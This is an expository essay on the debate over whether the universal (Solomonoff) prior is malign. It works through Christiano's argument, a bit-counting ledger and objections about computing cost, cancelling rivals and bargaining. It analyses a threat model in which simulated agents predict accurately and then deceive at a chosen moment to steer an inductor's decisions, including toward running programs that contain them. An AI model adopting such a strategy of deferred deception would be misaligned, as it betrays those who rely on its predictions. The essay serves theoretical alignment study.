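# Arguments that the universal prior is not seriously malign

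## The universal prior and the argument its critics answer

The universal prior is a way of assigning probabilities to strings of data before seeing any of them. Ray Solomonoff introduced it in 1964, and many writers call it the Solomonoff prior. It treats every computer program that could have produced a string as a possible explanation of that string, and gives short programs more weight than long ones. Solomonoff induction is prediction with this prior, conditioned on the data seen so far. No real machine can carry it out exactly, but philosophers and computer scientists study it as an ideal because it gives mathematical form to two old maxims about learning from experience, which are to keep every explanation that fits the facts and to prefer the simple ones.

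In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano argued that intelligent beings inside simulated universes could manipulate predictions made with the universal prior. Some very short programs simulate whole universes, and some of those universes will contain intelligent life. The inhabitants might work out that someone elsewhere uses the output of programs like theirs to make predictions, and might arrange that output to manipulate whoever is predicting. Christiano called such beings "consequentialists", meaning only that they have goals and act on them; they are called simulators here. The inductor is the person or machine that predicts with the prior. A prior is malign when simulators hold enough of its weight to steer the inductor's important predictions toward their own ends. Christiano thought they probably hold the largest share of that weight whenever someone uses the prior for a decision that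 matters.

Critics objected to the claim, and others replied to them. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page on the discussion forum LessWrong, lists posts on the subject from 2018 to 2025. Most of the dispute is about how many bits it takes to describe something, so we need to start with how the prior is calculated.

### Programs, lengths and weights

A program here is a finite string of zeros and ones. A universal machine is a computer that can imitate every other computer. Given a description of another machine, followed by that machine's input, it prints what that machine would have printed. Leon Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, uses a kind of universal machine that reads its program from left to right, writes output as it goes and never erases anything. Such a machine can print an endless stream from a finite program, which makes it suitable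 for modelling a sequence of observations.

Fix one universal machine and call it $U$. The universal prior of a string $x$ is then

$$M(x) = \sum_{w} 2^{-|w|}$$

where $|w|$ is the length of the program $w$ in bits and the sum runs over the minimal programs whose output on $U$ begins with $x$. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) gives the definition in this form. A program is minimal if cutting anything off its end would stop it from producing $x$. Without that condition, the same program would count again and again with useless bits tacked on.

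If each bit of the program is chosen by flipping a fair coin, the chance of getting a particular program of length $|w|$ is $2^{-|w|}$. So $M(x)$ is the probability that $U$, given coin flips as input, prints something that begins with $x$.

A toy example shows how prediction works. Suppose the data so far are 0101, and suppose (unrealistically) that only three programs produce them. Program A is 10 bits long and continues with a 0. Programs B and C are 12 and 15 bits long, and both continue with a 1. Their weights are $2^{-10}$, $2^{-12}$ and $2^{-15}$, in the ratio 32 to 8 to 1. The inductor therefore assigns probability 32/41, about 78%, to a 0 and 9/41, about 22%, to a 1. If the next bit is a 1, program A is ruled out. B and C keep their ratio of 8 to 1, so B now has 8/9 of the weight.

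The data did nothing to the odds between B and C, because both had fitted every bit. This holds in general. Bayes' rule multiplies each program's prior weight by the probability it gave to the data, and when two programs fit the data equally well that factor cancels:

$$\frac{\text{posterior of B}}{\text{posterior of C}} = \frac{2^{-|B|}}{2^{-|C|}} = 2^{|C|-|B|}$$

The ratio between two programs' prior weights depends only on the difference in their lengths. A ten-bit difference changes the weight by a factor of about a thousand, and a twenty-bit difference by a factor of about a million, whether the programs are fifty bits long or fifty million.

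The formula does not include running time. As Mark Xu points out in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), the fullest restatement of Christiano's argument, a program that repeats a step an enormous number of times can be shorter than one that repeats it fewer times, if the larger number is easier to write down. A program that simulates a universe from its first moment may therefore be shorter than one that simulates a single room, because a universe, unlike a room, can have simple starting conditions.

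### The choice of machine

Program length depends on the machine that runs the program, and nobody has found a principled way to choose one. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), call this a big open question in the field and see no answer coming. Sven Neth shows in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that the choice can change what an inductor predicts. A long run of zeros is simpler than some zeros followed by ones on a "natural" machine, but the order is reversed on a "gruesome" machine, where an inductor who has seen only zeros so far has no reason to expect another.

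Defenders of the prior usually reply that any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so switching machines changes the length of the shortest program for a string by at most a constant, and the different priors converge with enough data. Whether convergence also removes the simulators' influence is disputed. The constant can be large, however, and even a thirty-bit translator, which is tiny for software, can change the odds by a factor of about a billion. Xu concludes that the Solomonoff prior is really a family of priors, each of which favours different universes, and simulators can exploit this by looking for inductors whose machine gives the simulators' own universe a short program.

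### Two ways to predict a camera

Christiano's example is a camera built for an AI system in 2020. The inductor conditions on the camera's bits, which are the target stream, and uses the resulting predictions for economically significant decisions.

The direct hypothesis is a program that models the inductor's own world and reads the stream off from it. The laws of physics may be short, but the program needs more than those laws. Lang notes that any hypothesis predicting one observer's experience must describe both the universe and where in space and time that observer sits. For the camera, the second part must pick out the Earth among the planets and one sensor among everything on Earth, then specify how patterns of charge in that sensor become bits. None of this is natural in terms of fundamental physics, and Christiano thought the description would be considerably long. A competing hypothesis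 could therefore be shorter.

The competing program is roundabout, but it can still be short, as Xu illustrates with a joke about a version of Python in which the programmer must type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. Almost any program written directly in this language would be very long. But Python has a command that executes quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write nearly everything is to type that command in the tenfold style and put an ordinary program in the quotes. If the tenfold language had a security feature that ordinary Python lacks, the shortest programs would all bypass it. Similarly, in the universal prior, the shortest program for the camera's bits might simulate another universe in which somebody is already computing them.

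### Christiano's argument step by step

1. *Simple universes evolve agents.* A few bits suffice to lay down the laws of a rich universe. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one fixed rule, is the usual illustration, and Christiano guessed that Turing machines with only two to four internal states could do as well. If such a universe runs long enough, goal-directed life will probably arise somewhere in it, spread, and come to control most of what happens there.

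2. *The agents learn that their world is a short program.* Given perhaps a billion years of physics, they know their laws and their initial conditions. They try out many formal languages and see in which of them their universe has a short description. In the priors built on those languages, they realise, their own behaviour carries real weight.

3. *They find output rules they can control.* A simulated universe yields no string of bits until the program also says which features of it to print; that part is the output rule. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour from the year 2100, prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there is not. Whoever can move iron to the Moon can write on that channel. The rule is far too long to matter, so sensible agents would look for the shortest rules within their reach, and they could broadcast through many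 of them at once.

4. *They copy streams that matter.* The agents simulate other civilisations and look for those that consult a universal prior before important decisions. Then they broadcast copies of the data those civilisations are feeding into it. Wherever a copy matches an inductor's target stream, the program that contains the agents survives the conditioning.

5. *They predict well, then deviate at a chosen moment.* While the copy stays accurate, the agents' program keeps its weight. When a decision comes along that they want to influence, they broadcast a false continuation. Xu's example of a tempting decision is which computer program to write and run next, since simulators might steer the inductor into writing one that shares their values, or even one that contains them.

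One objection to the last step is that a program that predicts correctly for a while and then gives false predictions must be longer than one that just predicts correctly, so the prior should favour the second. Xu replies that the program's text contains only a universe and an output rule, not the plan to lie. The inhabitants arrive at the plan by thinking, just as chess players work out openings that aren't in the laws of physics. This seems right as a point about description length, but it leaves open how many simulated civilisations would adopt the plan. A civilisation that might or might not adopt it gives the inductor's data only part of its program's weight.

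Vlad Mikulik's clarification of July 2018 simplifies the argument further. Its premise is that, for some strings, it takes fewer bits to specify a program containing a reasoner who decides to output the string than to specify the string's "intended generator", which for a camera is the world plus the camera's location. The conclusion is that programs containing reasoners dominate the weight of those strings. The argument doesn't require aliens or evolution. Mikulik reads Christiano's story as one constructive way to support the premise, though a demanding one, because evolved reasoners have other uses for their resources. Mikulik was mostly convinced that some such effect exists, but doubted that simulators quite dominate the prior, and wondered why they would devote many resources to influencing it if hardly anyone acts on it in its true form.

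The clarification also explains that the simulators only have to be simpler than the other programs that predict the stream equally well, not simple in any absolute sense. For example, a simulator program has to specify when to start reading its universe, at some moment late enough for a civilisation to have done all this thinking, and that number seems to take many bits to write down. But the direct hypothesis has to specify when the camera starts recording, so both programs need extra bits for a start time.

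### The anthropic update

The simulators have to pick out this camera from among all the data streams in all possible worlds, and specifying the simulators takes further bits, so it is hard to see how they could gain anything. Christiano's answer is that they save bits by copying only streams that feed important decisions made with a prior that favours their universe. This saving became known as the anthropic update.

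That definition contains two restrictions. Simulators gain nothing by predicting a stream on which no decision depends, so they ignore nearly all streams. They also gain nothing from an inductor whose universal machine gives their universe a long description, because their program would have negligible weight in that inductor's prior whatever they broadcast. Xu describes this as a trade. No method of prediction beats the universal prior across all possible worlds, but simulators want to do well only in some of them, so they can give up accuracy where it brings them no influence and gain accuracy where it does.

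If the streams worth copying make up a fraction $f$ of all streams, weighted by the prior, then restricting attention to them saves $\log_2(1/f)$ bits. A fraction of one in 1,024 would save ten bits, and Xu's guesses imply a saving of about thirty or forty. The direct hypothesis doesn't get this saving because it consists of physics and coordinates, and a camera on which a major decision depends is no easier to locate than an idle one beside it.

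Christiano had a further reason to expect the simulators' share to grow. Some data streams feed important decisions made with the prior. Averaged over all the places where such decisions occur, no distribution predicts these streams better than the distribution of the streams themselves. If simulators can broadcast samples from that distribution, the data will favour them on average. But the average covers every such inductor in every universe, so a particular inductor may fare differently, and it is far from certain that simulators can broadcast such samples.

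### A ledger of bits

Comparing the two hypotheses comes down to comparing two sums. The breakdown below is this report's own, and the people in the debate do not use these letters.

| Entry | Hypothesis | What the bits specify |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Direct | The physics of the inductor's own world |
| *l* | Direct | Where and how to find the target stream in that world |
| *q* | Simulator | The physics of the simulators' universe |
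| *o* | Simulator | An output rule that the simulators control |
| *a* | Simulator | The simulators' choosing to take part |
| *r* | Simulator | Their picking this stream to copy |

Four of the entries, *p*, *l*, *q* and *o*, are lengths of program text. The other two, *a* and *r*, are probabilities expressed in bits. A program on a universal machine can keep reading coin flips after its instructions end and use them for the chance events in its universe. According to *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, a machine that has a description $d$ bits long and prints the string $y$ with probability $P(y)$ when fed coin flips adds at least $2^{-d}P(y)$ to the prior of $y$. For the simulators, $d$ is *q* + *o*. If the chance that they take part is $2^{-a}$, and the chance that they then copy this particular stream is $2^{-r}$, their hypothesis has a weight of about $2^{-(q+o+a+r)}$.

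Christiano made the same conversion in 2021, in a comment under Michael Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Christiano retold the story from the perspective of the simulated universe's inhabitants, who find that their physics amounts to a small Turing machine and take this as a clue that somebody's universal prior may contain them. If there is only a 1% chance that they attempt the manipulation, *a* is about 7 bits.

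The simulators win, in the sense of outweighing the direct hypothesis, if

$$q + o + a + r < p + l$$

and by the rule for posterior odds they win by a factor of 2 to the difference. Take invented totals of 490 bits for the simulators and 500 for the direct hypothesis. Both would be hopelessly improbable before any data came in. Once the data have eliminated everything else, the simulators would hold more than 99.9% of the weight.

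The entries are not independent, which makes the inequality less lopsided than it looks. To pick the camera, simulators must in effect pick the inductor's world and a place in it, which is what *p* and *l* specify. Suppose they sample streams from the inductor's own prior, restricted to the streams worth copying. Then *r* equals *p* + *l* minus the anthropic update, so *p* and *l* drop out of the comparison and the complexity of our physics no longer matters. The simulators win if the anthropic update, which is what they save by aiming well, is larger than *q* + *o* + *a*, the complexity added by having simulators do the aiming. Simulators who aim badly, or who cannot work out which streams are worth copying, have a larger *r* and may lose.

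Critics have challenged almost every part of this argument. Some say that simulators have better uses for their computers, which would make *a* large. Others don't dispute the sum but deny that holding weight means steering decisions, because rival manipulators pushing in opposite directions would cancel out. Cohen's dispute with Christiano over cameras and beacons is mainly about *o*, and whether the inhabitants of a program can find an output rule they control that is shorter than a rule for reading a camera. Under the direct-sampling hypothesis, a program without simulators draws the target stream from a distribution over important, exploitable data sources. This challenges the assumption that the simulators have only the direct hypothesis to beat. Attempts to count the bits on each side test the inequality itself by estimating each entry separately. The objection from enough data uses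 proven limits on the prior's total prediction error to challenge the assumption that simulators can keep doing harm once the inductor has seen a long stretch of the stream. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), disputes *r*, because beings inside a computer cannot run an uncomputable prior, or simulate anyone who does, to find out which streams to copy. Cole Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), raises a doubt that would remain even if every entry favoured the simulators: an inductor who reasons correctly and concludes that simulators control what it will see next may be right, in which case yielding to them is no error.

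## The objection that simulators have better uses for their computers

The universal prior does not penalise a program for running time, but the beings inside the program have limited computing resources. Any computer they use to model distant strangers is unavailable for other computations that would serve their goals. The pseudonymous writer X4vier made this objection to Christiano in June 2018, in the comments under a post that *Malign Prior Arguments* lists as "Weak arguments against the universal prior being malign". In terms of the ledger, the objection is that *a*, the penalty in bits for the simulators' choosing to take part, is much larger than Christiano supposed.

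### The bill and the prize

The first expense is the search for targets, which, as X4vier pointed out, would mean simulating all kinds of possible universes.

To copy the camera's data stream, a civilisation also has to know the history of the world around the camera. A rough model of how civilisations develop might show that someone will build such a camera, but not what passed in front of the lens on a particular afternoon. Christiano thought learning that history was the hardest part of the job, rather than the search across universes.

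The civilisation also has to study its own physics and the output rules somebody might attach to it, and X4vier thought it might have to simulate its own universe to do so. (Whether it could guess the right rule is the subject of the dispute over cameras and beacons.)

X4vier wrote that the simulators get only a "pretty measly influence over our beliefs" in return, partly because rivals with opposing values would be competing for it. The simulators might well prefer to use their computers for something else they want, such as simulating happy copies of themselves.

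Influence over beliefs may be worth more to simulators than it sounds, because beliefs guide decisions. In Christiano's 2021 version of the story, a civilisation that values flourishing could use this influence to bring about a good deal of it in another universe. But simulators gain nothing unless somebody acts on the prior. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu considers what happens if civilisations everywhere conclude that the prior is dangerous and refuse to use it. Nobody would then have a reason to manipulate it. This argument fails if some civilisations miss the danger or cannot coordinate to avoid it. Xu thinks that might happen in a universe with enormous computing power, where people could start making decisions with a close approximation to the prior as soon as someone thought of it. Such a universe would presumably also be among the hardest to simulate, so the likeliest users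 of the prior may be the hardest to influence.

### Who could afford it

Christiano first answered that the computations do not take very much computing power in total, and that simulators can run them once and broadcast the results through many output rules. When X4vier brought up the search across universes, Christiano admitted to having considered the computing power needed to simulate one world and pass on its camera's bits, rather than the power needed for the search. Christiano still thought the simulators had an easy enough job, but agreed that the question was complicated and that the 2016 post had not argued for this view.

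Xu gives a fuller version of the reply, which treats the size of the burden as an empirical question and the work involved as relatively fixed. Once simulators understand how civilisations come to use universal priors, they can apply that knowledge to a great many targets, so the work per target may be small even if the total is huge. This seems right for the search and for the simulators' study of their own physics. It is less convincing for exact histories, because every world has its own, and data from one camera can't be used to influence an inductor that receives data from another. Xu accepts that the burden would grow if the use of the prior in other universes turned out to be very sensitive to precise historical data.

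Some universes also have much greater computing resources than others. According to Christiano, it doesn't matter whether small universes can simulate us, as long as very big ones can and some of their inhabitants care about small universes. The program for a big universe need not be long. Christiano suggested measuring "large" against something like the largest 1% of universes in the prior, and counting only those reduces the simulators' weight in the prior by about 7 bits.

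The same reasoning applies to other obstacles. Christiano agreed that the inhabitants of some universes might struggle to find a simple model of their own physics, but thought this would hardly matter even if 90% of universes failed, unless many separate obstacles each stopped 90%. One such obstacle imposes a penalty of 3.3 bits on the simulators. Three independent ones leave one universe in a thousand, a penalty of 10 bits, and nine leave one in a billion, a penalty of 30 bits. The obstacles probably aren't independent, either, because a universe with computing power to spare would clear several at once.

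X4vier ended the exchange by agreeing with Christiano, but others have been harder to persuade. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, Wyeth takes the argument more seriously than before but still has many reservations.

### The cost of exact history

In the same exchange, Christiano made a concession about exact histories that matters more than the other demands on the simulators' computers. Suppose the simulators cannot spare the computation to reproduce the inductor's world exactly, and instead use an approximation that gives each correct bit a probability of 99%. The direct hypothesis simulates the world in full, since the prior does not penalize computation, and we can assume it gives every correct bit a probability of 1. The simulators then lose $-\log_2 0.99$, or about 0.0145 bits, relative to the direct hypothesis with each observation. They lose 14.5 bits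 after a thousand observations and 14,500 after a million, which would far exceed a lead of several hundred bits.

Christiano therefore allowed that the actual universal prior, conditioned on real data, could be benign. The concession does not extend to finite agents who try to reason with Solomonoff induction, because they can't tell whether a simulation is historically exact any better than the simulators can. Such an agent can't run the direct hypothesis in full and has only a rough idea of what physics and history imply for the camera, so the million observations do little to help it distinguish the two hypotheses.

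Even for the ideal calculation, the concession depends on how many simulators have enough computing power to reproduce history exactly. These simulators lose no weight as observations accumulate. If they make up 1% of the simulators' weight, counting only them reduces that weight by about 7 bits once, whereas the approximators' losses keep growing. So the difficulty of computing an exact history protects the ideal inductor only if simulators able to do it are absent or extraordinarily rare, which brings the question back to the very large universes.

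Xu suggests that an inductor could also deliberately exploit the amount of computation that simulation requires, by letting very precise historical data determine which universal machine it uses. Simulators who cannot spare the computation to reproduce that history do not know which version of the prior they face, and they lose the part of the anthropic update that depends on knowing it. Xu guesses that this part is worth a factor of a million to a billion, or 20 to 30 bits. The defence assumes that precise histories are hard to simulate, which may not be true in every universe, and that simulators in different universes cannot coordinate with one another.

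### The price of reluctance

Suppose the project takes a lot of computing power and most civilisations decide against it. If the simulators take part with probability $t$, then $a = -\log_2 t$. If they were certain to take part, their lead over the direct hypothesis would be $D = p + l - q - o - r$ bits, in the ledger's notation. With probability $t$ included, the odds in their favour are $t \cdot 2^D$ to 1. The table gives their share of the weight for three invented values of $D$, ignoring all other hypotheses.

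| Chance of taking part | Cost *a* in bits | Share if *D* = 10 | Share if *D* = 20 | Share if *D* = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 0 | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 91% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 19.9 | 0.1% | 51% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a billion | 29.9 | about 0.0001% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

Making participation a thousand times rarer adds only ten bits to the simulators' penalty, because the penalty is logarithmic. Reluctance would cancel a lead of 40 bits only if fewer than one civilisation in a trillion took part. That is a very strong claim about beings whose motives nobody knows, who may have billions of years to change their minds, and who may include small groups with projects of their own. In 2016, Christiano used a chance of one in a thousand as an illustration and expected the true figure to be a good deal higher.

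Cohen accepted the arithmetic but warned against treating ten bits as negligible, because the two hypotheses could also differ little in length. In the first column of shares, a one-in-a-thousand chance would bring them roughly level. So reluctance has to be extreme only if the simulators' lead is large, and we cannot settle the objection about computer use without estimating that lead. Cohen's guesses in 2021 implied that about one civilisation in a million would try to influence the prior. Christiano found this surprisingly low, though not totally indefensible, and said it would depend on how many resources the influence required.

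### Whether anyone would leave it to chance

A 1% chance of taking part could mean that one civilisation in a hundred is inclined to do so, rather than that each civilisation decides at random. Some civilisations will have unusual values, and Mikulik supposed that a few might try to influence the prior because they are confused about whether anyone uses it.

In Christiano's 2021 story, a single civilisation decides to make the attempt with a probability of 1%, and in the other 99% of worlds it devotes itself entirely to other things. Cohen objected that this replaces goal-directed behaviour with randomness. A mixture of two policies should not be worth more than the better of the two. For example, if $100 is more than you are willing to pay for a pair of shoes, you could buy them with a probability of 1% and spend only $1 on average, but you would also get the shoes only one time in a hundred.

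Christiano replied that the simulators' influence is not proportional to their chance of taking part. If simulators who are certain to take part have 1,000 times the weight of the direct hypothesis, they hold 99.9% of the total. If they halve their chance of taking part, they halve the computing they expect to use, but they still have 500 times the weight of the direct hypothesis and hold 99.8% of the total.

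The effect can make a project worthwhile when certain participation would be a loss. Suppose the lead is still 1,000 to 1 and the project uses resources worth ten times as much as complete control of the decision. A civilisation that is certain to take part loses about nine times the value of that control. One that takes part with a probability of 1% still outweighs the direct hypothesis by 10 to 1, so it gets 91% of the control and uses, in expectation, resources worth a tenth of complete control. More generally, some chance of taking part is worthwhile for a civilisation of this kind as long as the project's resources are worth less than $2^D$ times as much as complete control. That limit is 1,000 times here, and about a trillion times with a lead of 40 bits.

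This calculation leaves out rival simulators and any other hypothesis with more weight than the direct one, and Christiano acknowledged that either could spoil it. It also works only if the prior divides its weight between the coin's outcomes. If a universe contains chance events, the branch where the simulators take part keeps its share of the program's weight. Without chance events, the simulators in a given universe always make the same decision, so the 1% has to come from differences between universes.

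A civilisation might also not keep to the plan. In the example, the civilisation in the branch where the coin lands on "take part" must use resources worth ten times the prize, and would do better by its own standards to back out. If it can be expected to back out in every such branch, the real chance of its taking part is zero. Christiano's answer therefore works only if the inductor's beliefs follow the civilisation's policy. Christiano suggested that the civilisation might commit itself early enough for the inductor to reason about the commitment, that its behaviour might be predictable enough, or that the inductor might be able to simulate it. A civilisation that could carry out a small version of the project would not need the coin. Christiano did imagine it using only a tiny fraction of its energies, which could still amount to a billion billion years of work. But some of the work is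 hard to scale down, since half of an exact history may be worth nothing.

A more basic question than commitment is whether the simulators have any reason to act. No one runs all the programs in the universal prior. An inductor reasons about them, and the civilisation is imagined or, in Christiano's words, "reasoned about". Its members must therefore treat the correlation between their actions and a distant reasoner's conclusions about them as a reason to act. If only a small fraction of agents think this way, *a* goes up, and if none do, the argument fails however plentiful computing is. Christiano thought the argument was most robust when an inductor simulates the early history of civilisations to see whether they make such commitments, because the civilisations then have an ordinary causal reason to make them. Even so, Christiano said in 2021 that the main uncertainty was whether any sophisticated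 civilisation would be motivated to do this, and that the answer might depend on the inductor and how much time it had to reason.

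## The objection that rival manipulators cancel out

If many civilisations take part, they will probably want different things. Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* calls the resulting objection "canceling influence". For any given decision, about as many simulators should want to push the inductor one way as the other, so their efforts should cancel out. Clever simulators would foresee this, expect to have almost no influence, and give up.

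Critics who say that rival manipulators cancel out can mean that no simulator manages to steer the prediction. They can also mean that the inductor ends up with the true prediction, which doesn't follow from the first claim.

### How much cancels

Pushes cancel only if the rivals have similar weights. Suppose three universes of simulators have total penalties (*q* + *o* + *a* + *r* in the ledger) of 300, 310 and 320 bits. Their weights are in the ratio 1,048,576 to 1,024 to 1, so the first universe holds 99.9% of the total. Even if the other two both oppose it, they cancel almost none of its influence. Xu argues more generally that, because the prior penalises length exponentially, one simple universe may hold most of the influence over any given version of the prior.

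Now take 1,000 universes of equal length, each with simulators who are as likely to push a yes-or-no prediction up as down. The sum of *n* such independent pushes typically differs from zero by about $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 32 here. The net push is therefore about 3% of the total, or 0.1% with a million universes, so in this case the simulators fail to steer the prediction.

The first example leaves out that longer programs are also more numerous. Each extra bit halves a program's weight but doubles the number of possible programs. Suppose there is one universe of simulators at 300 bits, 1,024 at 310 and about a million at 320. Each group then holds a third of the weight, so the shortest program no longer dominates. It still sways the prediction, because its whole third pushes one way while the pushes within each of the larger groups mostly cancel. If its simulators want the inductor to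 predict "yes", about two-thirds of the total simulator weight ends up on "yes". Many weak rivals therefore do little to stop a strong one, and the objection works only if there are many rivals of nearly equal weight and none far ahead of them. Nobody knows whether that is the case. A reviewer of Xu's post complained that its counterarguments never address how many universes full of simulators there are below a given program length.

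Xu also speculates that influence might become more concentrated over time, because simulators who take over another universe could use it to broadcast as well, and so take over more. Xu thinks this effect might be quite strong or might amount to nothing. A universe with a longer program adds little weight, however. In the first example, the 300-bit universe would gain less than a tenth of a percentage point by capturing both of its rivals.

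The simulators' aims may not be random either. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* objected that if every kind of simulator exists somewhere, you can't infer anything about what the simulators want from the fact that you are in a simulation. Wyeth replied that their values may have regularities that make them "push in a common direction". For instance, nearly all of them would presumably want the inductor to hand over its resources, even if they disagree about who should get them.

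### Cancellation does not restore the truth

Suppose the inductor is used to predict whether a bridge will hold, and simulators outweigh the direct hypothesis by 1,000 to 1. The direct hypothesis gives a 99% probability that the bridge will hold. The simulators' weight is split evenly between broadcasts in which it holds and broadcasts in which it collapses. Their influences cancel exactly, and the inductor's probability is about 50%. This prior is useless for deciding whether to build the bridge, although it isn't malign in the strict sense because nobody is steering it.

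Cancellation can work a little better for a numerical quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature. If the simulators push the estimate up and down by equal amounts around the true value, the average is correct. But the spread is still wrong, so an inductor who has to prepare for extremes will prepare for the wrong ones.

The same distinction came up in 2018 in the comments under Mikulik's clarification. Some simulators will want the inductor to predict correctly and will promote the correct prediction, while others will promote something else. It is unclear which side would win. Either way, programs containing simulators would control nearly all of the prediction, and the length of the direct hypothesis would hardly affect it.

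In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai considers a universe whose inhabitants run a trillion simulations of a planet that uses the prior, each with hidden machinery for altering events at crucial moments. People on the planet should then expect departures from their usual physics, perhaps in many directions. Wei Dai argues that they would have strong reasons to study how these departures are distributed instead of assuming that they cancel.

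Simulators who are indifferent to a decision help the inductor more than rival manipulators do. Xu argues that rivals would seldom compete over the same decision, because civilisations with different values care about different decisions, and very few universes may be both simple enough to matter and interested in any particular decision. But a civilisation that is copying the camera's stream to influence a later decision must keep copying it accurately until then, so its weight supports the true prediction in the meantime. If nine-tenths of the simulators' weight belongs to such civilisations, the inductor gives the truth a probability of at least 90%.

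### Taking turns

Rivals might also avoid one another by agreement. Xu supposes that 100 universes with equal influence and different preferences compete over every decision. Each could exert influence with a probability of 1% and receive, in expectation, a hundredth of the resources at stake, which may be a good deal if the resources are vast. Xu expects the manipulators to keep to this arrangement for the reasons behind functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses as though deciding for every agent with the same decision procedure. A manipulator considering cheating should therefore expect those in the other 99 universes to cheat as well.

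Drawing lots doesn't prevent cancellation if each civilisation tosses its own coin and the coin is a true chance event in its universe. The prior then contains every outcome of every toss. Each universe has 1% of its weight in the branches where its civilisation takes part, so all 100 civilisations still try to influence the predictions, in the same proportions as before but with 6.6 bits less weight each. The prior's division of weight between a coin's outcomes helps Christiano's civilisation that takes part with a probability of 1%, but here it works against the simulators.

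To take turns, the universes need a draw with one definite result for each decision. Each universe could, for example, compute a pseudo-random number from a description of the decision. If these draws are independent, no universe takes part in 37% of decisions, exactly one does in another 37%, and two or more do in the remaining 26%. A common schedule that assigns each decision to one universe would avoid these gaps and overlaps, but the universes would all have to arrive at the same schedule and the same list of participants without communicating.

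### Bargaining

The simulators could also pool their influence. Xu suggests that they might form collectives through acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate cooperate based on predictions of each other's behavior. Christiano told X4vier in 2018 that simulators would probably agree to use their influence to promote compromise values, though he admitted that this was a minority view.

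Suppose two blocs of equal weight want an inductor's resources for different purposes. If they oppose each other, both use up computing power and neither gets anything. If both stay out, they save the computing power but still get nothing. If they steer the inductor into devoting half of its resources to each purpose, both gain. Such a bargain is impossible only when one bloc's gain is exactly the other's loss. That should be uncommon, because an inductor left alone would spend its resources on its own aims, which may be worth little to either bloc. This is a serious problem for the last step of the objection, because simulators who can predict one another well enough to foresee cancellation and give up can probably also find a bargain that is better than giving up.

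The people using the inductor might even take part in the bargain. Xu considers a case in which humanity, in desperation, uses the prior to construct the goals that will govern its entire future. Those goals would probably come from some simulated universe, but if trade between universes works, they might include some fraction of human values.

Wyeth lists coordination among the obstacles that simulators face. The inhabitants of a computable universe have no oracle for the universal prior, a device that would tell them the probabilities it assigns, and this may make it hard for them to reason about one another. nostalgebraist's main argument against targeting an uncomputable prior at all rests on a related difficulty. Failing to coordinate would leave the simulators in conflict and worse off, but it would not by itself give the inductor the true prediction.

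Rivals may also live in the same universe. One commenter under Xu's post thought an intergalactic war over what to output was more likely than a conspiracy to influence the prior. Factions within one universe can at least negotiate in the ordinary way, and they have more than one output rule to fight over. In Christiano's 2016 account, simulators choose where to exert influence partly by considering what other civilisations will try to influence.

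### Why giving up would not last

Christiano's main answer to X4vier does not require the simulators to agree with each other. If so few take part that the prior is benign, then by the original argument a civilisation that joins in gains a great deal of influence. If so many take part that each gains very little, the prior is already malign, and the critic has conceded the point. Christiano agreed that competition limits manipulation, because with too many manipulators each would gain too little. But on this argument, manipulation reaches that limit only when manipulators hold a large majority of the prior's weight.

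A simple model shows how this works. Let each civilisation that takes part have *k* times the weight of the direct hypothesis, and let the work cost it a fraction *c* of what complete control of the decision is worth. If *n* civilisations take part, each holds a share of

$$\frac{k}{1+nk}$$

and more will join until this share has fallen to *c*. At that point the direct hypothesis holds a share of *c*/*k*. Suppose the work costs 1% of the value of control. If each civilisation has only the same weight as the direct hypothesis, 99 of them take part and the direct hypothesis is left with 1%. If each has 1,000 times its weight, about 100 take part and the direct hypothesis is left with a thousandth of 1%. On the other hand, if each civilisation has only a thousandth of the weight of the direct hypothesis, nobody joins, because even a civilisation without rivals would get less than it spends.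 So the argument shows that rivalry alone can't keep the prior benign. It doesn't show that manipulation is worthwhile to begin with.

The model treats a civilisation's benefit as proportional to its share of the weight, even when others are pushing the opposite way. This is reasonable if the civilisation decides independently. Opposing votes cancel in an election, but each voter still changes the margin by one vote. Likewise, each of 1,000 equally weighted universes adds a thousandth of the weight to one side, whatever the others do.

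The assumption fails for civilisations that expect their opponents to reason exactly as they do. If one civilisation's joining means that an equal and opposite rival also joins, it gains nothing by joining. It then makes sense to give up, unless the two can bargain.

### Deceivers who are also users

In the comments under the 2024 post, nostalgebraist used this sort of reasoning to argue that nobody would manipulate the prior at all. Suppose that every civilisation lives inside some program and uses the universal prior, or something like it, to work out which one. Then the would-be manipulators also rely on the prior, and by broadcasting false data they help to make reality a place where beings like them cannot trust their own predictions. If everyone reasons alike, a civilisation that chooses to manipulate others is in effect choosing that others will manipulate it. Some gain control only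 at the expense of others, and all of them use scarce resources on the computing. They would all be better off if nobody manipulated the prior, so, reasoning alike, they all choose not to.

Xu describes a different symmetry, in which civilisations everywhere conclude that the prior is dangerous and stop using it, whereas in nostalgebraist's version they keep using it and are right to trust it. Nobody manipulates anything in either outcome, but the two imply opposite advice for an inductor. Another participant in the discussion at first thought that manipulators would hold back only because users had learned to protect themselves, but later agreed that an equilibrium in which users trust the prior was also possible.

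According to nostalgebraist, a civilisation would not gain by deviating from the others if users only reason abstractly about what civilisations generally do, because nobody is looking at that civilisation in particular. The exact universal prior is different because it counts a lone deviator at full weight. An inductor that computes the exact prior also cannot exist inside a program, so it is never a deceiver itself and the symmetry does not protect it.

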